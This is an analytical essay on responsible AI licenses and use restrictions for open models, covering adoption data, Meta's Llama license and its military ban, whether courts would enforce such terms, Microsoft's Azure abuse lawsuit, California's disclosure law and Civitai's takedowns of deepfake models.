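McDuff and colleagues found that about 40,000 repositories had adopted responsible AI licenses by the end of 2023. The licenses' 24 percent share on Hugging Face in January 2024 came to 41,700 models, up from 209 in September 2022. Image generators were the most common type, which suggests that many developers inherited the license instead of choosing it, because the flow-down clause required anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to keep its restrictions. The count therefore partly reflects Stable Diffusion's popularity. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licenses by downloads, RAIL licenses came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

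A second count, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), covered 1.7 million Hugging Face models, almost 650,000 of which had a license. RAIL licenses made up 12.1 percent and ordinary open-source licenses 61.5 percent. These seem to be shares of the licensed models. If so, since January 2024 the number of RAIL models had grown to nearly 80,000, but their share had halved.

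Some of that fall may come from differences in what researchers count. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, April 2025) put AI-specific licenses at 19 percent of the models whose license it recorded, a higher share probably because it included Llama's. Adding Llama 2 to the January 2024 figure gives 26 percent, so the share also fell under this broader definition, but by less.

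*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a 2026 scan of about 2.9 million models by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found that nearly 70 percent had no license. Among the rest, the most common were two permissive licenses, Apache and then MIT, followed by the OpenRAIL family. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. RedMonk did not check whether the labels were correct, so it counted Llama-based models mislabeled as Apache as open source.

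In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models downloaded most in January 2026. Of these, 61.4 percent had permissive licenses. Another 17.8 percent had custom licenses with use restrictions, such as Llama's, and 3.4 percent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2 percent of the sample, have permissive licenses. Alibaba has also published a usage policy, but the models' own pages don't mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with a license like Apache, which already grants broad rights without those limits.

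Some prominent developers have also switched. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and then its R1 model under the MIT license. Meta still maintains the Llama license, but in 2026 it released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL license to an open-source one and back. Overall, the share of developers' releases that carry use restrictions is falling. This may be due as much to the popularity of Qwen as a base model as to any change in developers' views on restrictions.

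### What the license audits measured

Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada also traced models into the applications that use them. They selected 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They parsed each file to check that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They then ran a license scanner on the license files in each of the 136,375 remaining repositories. Finally, they compared each model's license with the application's, using a table of which licenses are compatible.

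Of 362,424 steps from a model to an application, 128,568 (35.5 percent) failed the comparison. In about 97 percent of the failures, a permissive license had replaced a more restrictive one, and most of those restrictive licenses were AI-specific. Only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with AI-specific licenses kept an AI-specific license.

These figures show that the flow-down clause mostly fails in public code, so somebody who reads an application's license will rarely learn what the model's developer has forbidden. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a different sample limited to models with declared training data, AI-specific licenses were kept in 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. For StarCoder, 314 of 321 applications with a known license had dropped the model's terms. Restrictions are also lost earlier, when one model is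 built on another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts in 34.8 percent of the license sequences traced between models. In 19.3 percent of those conflicts, an ordinary license followed one with AI-specific restrictions.

The 35.5 percent figure is much weaker evidence of broken licenses, and it is no evidence of misuse, because Jewitt and colleagues did not examine what the applications did. A recipe finder can drop BLOOM's restrictions without giving medical advice, and a company can copy every restriction into its terms and still sell a tool that predicts crime. People who misuse a model privately don't usually publish their code on GitHub, so most of them aren't in the sample.

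Many of the 128,568 failures may not breach a license. An application that only tells the user's computer to fetch a model from Hugging Face doesn't clearly distribute that model, and an MIT license on the application may cover only the programmer's own code. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of repositories using proprietary models through an API also had permissive licenses, which don't remove those models' terms of service. The result also depends heavily on the compatibility table. The same data gave a failure rate of 3.2 percent with a European Union table and 1.1 percent with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably prefer their own table because the others don't account for AI-specific licenses, but it assumes that an application must always carry the model's terms.

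Carelessness probably explains more of the loss than a wish to escape the restrictions. Developers could have fixed 86.4 percent of the conflicts by choosing another license for their application. They also neglect the terms of MIT and Apache licenses, which don't restrict use but require people who redistribute a work to keep the license text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8 percent of models labeled with such licenses didn't include the text. Even when a model came with complete documents, only 5.75 percent of applications preserved its notice.

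Better software could restore lost labels, but it would not reveal forbidden uses. A scanner can detect that a program loads BLOOM, but not whether a hospital is running the program. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". They suggest hiding marks in a model's output to identify its source and creating a public forum for reporting violations. Either might help a developer trace harmful output back to a model, but the developer would still have to find the person who produced it.

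### LLaMA leaks after a week

Meta's first LLaMA came with tighter limits than either of the 2022 licenses. On February 24, 2023, the company offered the language model to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations, who had to request access and agree to a non-commercial license. A week later somebody posted a link to the complete package on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another, so no central host could delete the file.

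People who got LLaMA this way had never agreed to Meta's license. Meta therefore relied on copyright, which doesn't require an agreement. In the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, Meta's agent asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, saying it hosted the model or helped people download it. The agent added that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

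One letter dealt with hundreds of pages that anyone could have found with a search, but it did not affect the BitTorrent copies or the files already on people's computers. The letter also depended on Meta owning a copyright in the weights, which is legally doubtful. Meta replaced the research-only rule in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most companies to use it commercially. It may have planned this change before the leak.

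### The Llama license and the Chinese military

The newer Llama license lets people use, change and redistribute the model, but a company whose services have more than 700 million users must ask Meta for separate permission. That condition affects Meta's largest competitors and is unrelated to misuse. A separate acceptable use policy lists the forbidden uses. Unlike the BLOOM license, the Llama license lets Meta terminate the agreement for any breach, after which the user must delete the model, according to *Llama Community License Agreement* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

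Meta's policy for Llama forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used the model anyway. The report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a June 2024 paper by six researchers. Some worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The six had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. A separate paper, by researchers at a state aircraft company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

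It isn't entirely clear which license applied to ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 as the base model but date its release to February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out. If the researchers used the first version, they needed Meta's approval and had to follow the research license. If they used Llama 2, the ban on military use applied. Meta's policy director, Molly Montgomery, said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

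Meta doesn't seem to have detected the breach itself. The breach became public because the researchers published a paper. If the army had kept the work secret, journalists would have had nothing to find. Meta could have terminated the license and demanded that the Chinese military laboratory delete the model, but it had no way to make the laboratory comply, and there is no public sign that it tried.

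It is also unclear how much harm the breach did. The paper didn't say whether ChatBIT was in service, and Reuters couldn't confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most language models. She had an interest in playing the matter down, but fine-tuning on so little data would mainly teach a model the vocabulary and style of a field. The ban also matters less now that DeepSeek and Alibaba release strong models under licenses without military restrictions. Even if Meta could block Chinese military researchers from using Llama, they would lose little by switching to one of these models.

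On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US agencies working on defense and national security could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta made an exception for these users and kept the general ban. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still has an entry for government agencies and their partners who aren't sure whether the license or policy permits their use. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that Meta moved the policy to a new web address in August 2026 without changing its scope.

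The exception suggests that for about a year the ban did more to restrain the military users Meta turned out to be willing to supply than those it wanted to exclude. An American defense contractor needed permission because it has lawyers who read license terms and a reputation to protect with Meta and the Pentagon. The Chinese researchers went ahead without permission.

Meta has had more success with people it can contact. In 2026 it sent a legal notice to an open-source project called Heretic, which then removed its modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

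### Legal departments and norms

Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat works on people who can be found, have something to lose and read the terms. Supporters of these licenses don't expect them to stop an army or an anonymous harasser. Large companies do fit Mitchell's description. SK Telecom tells its developers to consult the company's open-source office before they build a service on a language model. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's Llama license in its product documentation. RunDiffusion stopped installing InsightFace's face swapper because the swapper's license is non-commercial.

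These examples show that companies read licenses and sometimes change what they offer, but none shows a company abandoning a harmful product because of a responsible AI license. Such a case would be hard to find, since a lawyer's advice against a project rarely becomes public. The licenses also add limited deterrence, because the law already forbids many of the listed uses, and a company willing to risk prosecution probably won't be stopped by a license. They can make the most difference for lawful uses that the developer objects to, such as medical advice from an unreliable model or crime prediction for the police.

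The other argument is that if enough teams state the same limits in their licenses, others may come to regard those limits as ordinary professional standards, even if nobody sues. The French government's center for digital regulation already prefers open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". A ready-made license also lets a small team state its limits without hiring a lawyer. Responsible AI Licenses, the volunteer initiative that promotes these licenses, says that without them developers must choose between sharing their work and controlling how people use it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such licenses, and all of them described this conflict.

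The evidence that a norm is forming is mixed. People created 308 licenses in 14 months with an online license generator offered by McDuff and colleagues. The generator inserts ten restrictions automatically, so their presence in every license is little evidence of what users wanted. Even the most popular optional restriction, a ban on deceiving people, appeared in only a quarter of the licenses. The falling share of RAIL licenses on Hugging Face is also evidence against a norm forming.

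Mitchell raises the possibility that a license may mainly help developers feel or appear blameless when they release something dangerous. In May 2023 Stability AI (2023) told a congressional committee that people used Stable Diffusion "subject to our ethical use license". That was true, but a legislator who didn't know that the company couldn't check on home users could easily have thought the license was a working safeguard.

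### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to restrictions on use on principle. Its definition bars licenses from discriminating against fields of endeavor, so a programmer can combine software from hundreds of sources without asking whether each author approves of the project. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organization accuses Meta of redefining "open source" for its own benefit.

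The principle also has practical reasons behind it. Restrictions written to stop abusers can affect other people. When BigScience asked for comments on its license in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher pointed out that the ban on undisclosed machine-written text affected the entire field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking sentences. The method can't work if the text has to disclose that a machine wrote it. Use restrictions can also conflict with other licenses. The GNU General Public License forbids adding restrictions to the software it covers, so a developer may be unable to combine such software with a model under an OpenRAIL license. A company that can forbid harmful uses can also exclude anyone it chooses. Commenters on the Open Source Initiative's post complained that Meta's license for Llama 4 shut out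 Europeans.

Defenders of responsible AI licenses agree that the licenses should not be called open source. McDuff and colleagues use the term "OpenRAIL" to distinguish them from open-source licenses, and they want use restrictions to be optional. They also note that some developers would not release a model at all if they couldn't restrict its use. In those cases, a restricted release gives researchers more freedom than no release. Vague or excessive clauses can be corrected, and the Stable Diffusion license already left out the clause that troubled the steganography researcher.

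This reply is more convincing for BLOOM than for Llama. BigScience had no competitors to hold back and applied the same list of restrictions to everyone, whereas Meta wrote commercial conditions into its license and later exempted favored governments from the military ban. But people who combine many components still bear a burden, whether or not the restrictions prevent any harm. This is a real weakness, since they are the people most likely to read a license.

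Unrestricted licenses also have a drawback. If Chinese military researchers fine-tune Muse Glimmer, Meta won't be able to call the use unauthorized, because the Apache license permits it.

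## Whether courts will enforce licenses and terms of use

When Meta asked GitHub to remove copies of LLaMA in 2023, it relied on a copyright that may not exist. Meta eventually stopped sending takedown notices because the model kept spreading and people began to contest them. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most restrictions on AI models have a similar weakness. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they review American law and conclude that developers would struggle to enforce their licenses and terms in court.

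### Copyright in outputs and weights

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. A license lets others do these things on conditions. Someone who copies the work and breaks a condition infringes the copyright, and the owner can sue even if the two never made a contract. This applies only to terms that limit the permission itself. Courts treat other terms as promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. BLOOM's license doesn't say that a user who breaks the rules loses the right to use the model, so its restrictions might count only as promises even if BigScience had a copyright.

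American copyright law protects only works by human authors, so a purely generated picture has no copyright owner. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture but the machine determines how to carry out the description. If a user adds enough creative work of her own, any copyright belongs to her and not to the AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic assign users the companies' rights in the output, "if any".

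Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

A serious counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although hardly any programmer writes it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer did write, whereas nobody writes an earlier version of the weights. Their answer is persuasive, but it rests on an analogy, and they cite no court ruling on weights. A judge could still decide that selecting the data and shaping a model's behavior takes enough creativity for copyright protection.

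A developer could also claim that its model contains a protected collection of training data. But most developers don't own that data, and they are telling courts in other cases that their models don't store it. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can run the weights with other software.

### Agreement, and people who never agreed

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which enforces promises between the people who made them. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button and reject terms that were only posted on a website. They sometimes enforce terms mentioned beside a sign-in button. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to click to accept the terms, but people can often get the same models elsewhere without agreeing to anything. In January 2024 a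 federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken Meta's terms by collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts, because Bright Data could collect them without logging in.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a programmer accepts Llama's license and then uploads a copy of the model without the license. Meta could sue her for breach of contract, but not a stranger who downloads her copy and never agreed to the license. If Meta owned a copyright in the weights, it could sue the stranger too. Flow-down clauses are meant to solve this problem by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on its terms, but as the license audits showed, developers often drop them.

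### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs contracts, but federal law displaces, or "preempts", state law that conflicts with it or covers the same subject. Preemption can prevent a company from using a contract to give itself what amounts to a copyright. This applies even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, because Congress deliberately left that material free for anyone to use.

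Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, affects only the parties to it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control their reproduction, which is a matter for copyright law.

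Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). He asked whether enforcing X's ban on copying users' posts would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, and decided that it would create a "private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley's analysis suggests that three common restrictions would fare differently under these approaches:

| Restriction | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Courts that follow *Genius* or *X Corp.* |
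|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models on the output | May survive preemption, but could still fail as a restraint on competition | Likely to fail |
| No commercial use | Very likely to survive | Could fail, especially if the forbidden use consists of copying |
| No impersonation or malicious code | Likely to survive | Uncertain, but stronger if the term is specific and concerns harm rather than copying |

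Courts are therefore most likely to enforce the restrictions that most protect the public. For example, if OpenAI sued the organizers of a disinformation campaign, it could argue that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to the copying of text.

### Damages and reluctant plaintiffs

A developer that proves a breach of contract still has to prove its own loss to recover damages, because damages normally compensate the person who sues. A reader who commented on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* argued that the amount would usually be zero, since misuse of a model harms somebody else. The user who makes sexual images of a former classmate with Stable Diffusion harms the classmate, who has no contract with him, and Stability AI would find it hard to show any loss. The company could ask for an injunction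 ordering him to stop, but it would have to find him first.

Developers also have a reason not to test their terms in court. They train models on web pages whose terms often forbid it. A ruling that such terms are enforceable would help those websites enforce theirs, so a developer that won a case against one user might lose access to valuable training data. Henderson and Lemley think this may make companies less willing to enforce even their rules on responsible use.

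Other laws give developers limited help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal, or removes the filter from a downloaded model, therefore probably doesn't violate the act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't violate this ban.

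### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction. A suit Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, is close to a counterexample. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft accused ten people of using stolen credentials to break into its Azure OpenAI Service.

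Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group got past the service's filters and made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Some members supplied the tools and sold access, and others made the pictures. Microsoft asked for damages and an injunction under six bodies of law:

| Law | What it forbids | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
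| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized access to computers | The group entered with customers' stolen credentials |
| DMCA | Breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, or supplying tools for it | The credentials system was a lock on Microsoft's software |
| Lanham Act | Misleading use of trademarks | Hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running an enterprise through a pattern of crime | The group committed repeated fraud together |
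| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with another's property | The group burdened Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting other people's contracts | The group used up services that customers had paid for |

Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract. The group had used other people's accounts, so Microsoft would have had trouble showing that the group's members had accepted the terms. Microsoft also sued three users who, by its own account, did not appear to have made any forbidden images. Its suit was more about the break-in than about what people did afterwards. Henderson and Lemley's observation therefore still holds after this case, although only narrowly. Microsoft did claim copyright in its filtering software, which it described as including "creative models". That claim could have tested part of Henderson and Lemley's argument if the defendants had contested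 it.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* dates the report of the seizure order to January 10, 2025. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. No final judgment or damages award has come to light. For 2,500 acts of breaking a digital lock, the minimum number alleged, statutory damages would range from $500,000 to $6.25 million, but collecting them from people in four countries would be difficult.

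Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the seizure, suspected members began blaming one another and some people in the group's channels posted personal information about the company's lawyers. Microsoft calls this evidence of a powerful deterrent. These reactions show that the suit frightened people, but not that they stopped. Microsoft says it had already ended the use of the stolen credentials by replacing them months before it sued. The suit then helped it identify people and take down a website, which replacing credentials could not do.

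If a paying customer had made the same pictures, Microsoft would have a straightforward contract claim, because the customer would have agreed to its terms. But after *Van Buren* the hacking claim would be weak, and Microsoft's losses might be small. Closing the account would be cheaper and faster than suing.

Microsoft has since included a breach of contract claim in a suit over another kind of service. internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026) describes the suit, which is against people who allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy. They sold the certificates to criminals, who used them to disguise malware. By late May 2026, Microsoft had obtained a temporary restraining order and was asking for a longer injunction. The case could show how courts treat someone who opens an account to break the service's rules, but it won't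 settle whether a model license is enforceable.

### Statutes instead of private rules

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them. A company writes its terms alone and has more to gain from enforcing a ban on competition than a ban on harassment. A statute goes through a political process and applies to everyone, including people who never accepted the company's terms. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used state law to sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The suit didn't depend on a model license.

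Henderson and Lemley concede that the First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but that a private company can refuse to let people use its model for either. The best reply to their argument is therefore that nothing would replace such terms if courts ignored them all. They also accept that courts may enforce a specific restriction against a user who clicked to accept it, particularly where judges follow *ProCD*.

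Their argument is also about American law, and developers may have more success enforcing their terms in other countries. A post on SpicyIP, an Indian intellectual property blog, notes that copyright preemption isn't relevant in India, but finds other grounds in Indian law for rejecting bans on competition.

A law against sexual deepfakes can give the victim a right to sue once she finds out, or allow a prosecutor to act for her, though it doesn't make misuse on a private computer easier to detect. Statutes are therefore the better tool where misuse has a clear victim, while license terms matter more for uses that are lawful.

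### California's required license terms

California has combined the two approaches in a statute that requires developers to put certain terms in their licenses. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a hidden disclosure in generated content so that people can trace it to an AI system. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add this disclosure. If the developer knows that a licensee has disabled that ability, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

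Henderson and Lemley see little incentive to comply with a license term that no court will enforce. They may be too pessimistic here, because the act itself requires the licensee to stop, and that duty doesn't obviously depend on a copyright in the weights. But the duty applies only to licensees, and a person who downloads an unlabeled copy from a stranger may have no license to revoke.

In 2026 California legislators considered amendments in a bill, SB 1000. Kühn (2026) quotes the main provisions in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. A developer would have 72 hours to end an "identifiable" licensee's permission after discovering that the licensee had made a forbidden change. But the bill would not require developers to monitor or investigate licensees, so a developer that didn't check for forbidden changes might never have to end anyone's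 permission.

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the AI company Black Forest Labs in opposing the changes. According to Kühn, who was writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy and supports the law, they object that open-source licenses are irrevocable and that a duty to terminate them contradicts this principle. He disagrees for three reasons:

- Permissive licenses such as MIT allow people who redistribute software to add terms, so a company could add the ones California requires.
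- The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who share modified software to keep it open, already ends when someone violates it. If another legal duty makes compliance with the GPL impossible, the GPL tells the distributor to stop distributing.
- GitHub named no AI system that the law would keep from release, and none of the widely used systems is free software anyway.

The first two points show that a developer can obey both the license and the law, but only by making the model less open. Adding a termination clause to the MIT license takes away the simple permission that makes it popular. If the GPL conflicts with the law, everyone affected must stop sharing the software, which is close to what the law's opponents fear. Kühn's request for an example is a stronger point. But DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are under the MIT license, shows that the issue isn't purely hypothetical,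 even if published weights alone don't meet his standard for free software. The bill was still pending when he wrote on July 3, 2026.

### People who obey unenforceable terms

A term can affect behavior even if no court would uphold it. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. They studied clauses on copyright and legal disputes, but one of their conclusions also applies to use restrictions. Citing earlier research, they warn that a term may still intimidate users after it is declared void, so companies still have a reason to include it. Henderson and Lemley cite a related finding by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't make them.

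In one large study that Newman and Sawicki cite, only 0.2 percent of internet users opened the linked terms. An unenforceable rule therefore mostly affects the few people who read it and those a company threatens with it.

AI researchers often belong to one of these groups, and they have much more to fear from terms of use than an anonymous harasser does. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from deliberately removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so a researcher who tests how easily they can be removed has to violate the policy. The image company Midjourney once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were testing at the time whether image models reproduce protected works, and Midjourney removed the warning after they objected.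 Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies didn't like.

Newman and Sawicki recommend that legislators void certain one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that overuse them. A penalty would discourage companies from keeping a clause just because it frightens people. The law would have to be narrow, because nobody yet knows which use restrictions a court would uphold. A developer that could be fined for guessing wrong might delete its ban on harassment along with its ban on competition.

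## Takedowns of deepfake tools, from DeepNude to Civitai

Takedown is the quickest response to a tool for making sexual deepfakes, because a website that hosts files can delete one without asking a court whether anybody agreed to its terms.

DeepNude, a program from 2019, was an early example. It turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, and it ran on the user's own computer. In late June, a day after the news site Motherboard wrote about it, its pseudonymous maker withdrew it, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. He could not recall the copies already sold, and some of these soon circulated on file-sharing and chat services. In July GitHub removed repositories containing versions of the code, citing its rules against sexually obscene content.

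### What Civitai hosted

Civitai opened in November 2022 and grew into a much larger source of such tools. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users. In an Oxford study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 15 million downloads of deepfake models from the site. They identified these models in two ways.

For the main count, Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that nearly all of these models produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the model's title. By the end of December 2024 there were 34,439 models with the tag, 80 percent of them LoRA add-on files.

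They then searched both Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight image model. After dropping rarely downloaded models and copies of the base models, they labeled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 were deepfake models, all but 197 of them on Civitai, and 96 percent of these depicted women. That percentage applies to this smaller sample, not to the 34,439 models, but the larger group seems similar, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted a woman.

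Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, because tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, while one had shared 975.

Only 14.5 percent of the models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". These tags can't show how many users were making sexual images. Some users may have wanted harmless pictures of actors, but uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

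The study's abstract says the models violated the hosts' terms, but its detailed findings on Civitai are more cautious. The site prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context". This rule applied only to what visitors could see on the site, such as the example pictures beside a model. An uploader could comply by posting a model of an actress with a picture of her in a winter coat, even if everyone who downloaded the model used it to make nude images of her. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that such models broke the intent of the rule but not its wording.

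Hugging Face had a stricter rule that barred content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. None of the model descriptions in the study mentioned consent, so the deepfake models there probably broke its terms.

Civitai enforced its rules about minors more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors, though they may have missed some because uploaders have good reason to hide illegal models. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. The contrast suggests that Civitai was able to screen models but chose not to screen those of adults.

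### Paid requests for real people

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let a user describe a model or picture and offer a reward to whoever made the best one. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one early request concerned a private person with no significant online presence. Bounties let people without the skill to make a deepfake get one for a few dollars.

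In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used Civitai's own ratings of the example pictures to decide whether a request was explicit. A language model then picked out possible requests for real people, and a human reviewer checked each one. This left 323 deepfake requests (7 percent), 289 of them targeting women. Only 24 were explicit, but that number is probably too low, because for explicit requests the language model was given only the title and description and would have missed any that identified the woman only in a photograph.

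Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people, stating that only worksafe images and non-commercial use were allowed and giving the person depicted a way to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6 percent of the worksafe deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3 percent), a sample too small to give a precise rate.

The 14 explicit requests that did have the notice are stronger evidence of weak enforcement. Civitai had marked each request as involving a real person and had rated at least one example picture in each as unsuitable for work. The notice said such pictures weren't allowed, but the requests were still on the site. Civitai could have found them by checking which requests had both labels.

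In August 2024 Civitai banned all requests for real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued after the ban, but they don't give separate counts for the two periods, so the ban may still have reduced the number. The most active fifth of the people who posted deepfake requests were responsible for 56 percent of them. Closing a few dozen accounts might therefore have noticeably reduced the number of requests, unless those users opened new ones.

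### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Civitai's stricter rules tended to follow press reports and pressure from companies it depended on. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, knew the generator was producing images that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML introduced a filter, then ended its relationship with Civitai within days, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

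Payment processors, which handle card payments for websites, had more influence. In April 2025 they pressed Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme sexual content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it.

A month later, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, however innocent. The ban covered public figures and private individuals, and even fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai attributed the ban to the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. It also wrote that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished within the week.

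Payment partners were probably the immediate cause of Civitai's ban on content depicting real people. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, so it didn't require Civitai to remove a picture of a fully clothed actor, and platforms had another year before their duties under the act began. The law and press reports probably still mattered indirectly, because they gave payment companies a reason to avoid the site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* partly credits the outlet's own reporting for Civitai's changes that spring. That claim is self-interested but plausible, since 404 Media had been writing about the site for a year and a half.

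Payment companies can enforce a rule quickly because they can threaten a site's whole income without proving that any particular user did something wrong. For the same reason, they have little incentive to be precise. The models that Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire, and nobody could appeal to a payment company to keep them.

Payment processors also lose their influence over a site once they drop it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) cites Civitai as an example of a site that turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream processor withdrew. Civitai accepted the ban because it hoped to find new payment partners. A site that had given up on card payments would not have had that reason to accept it.

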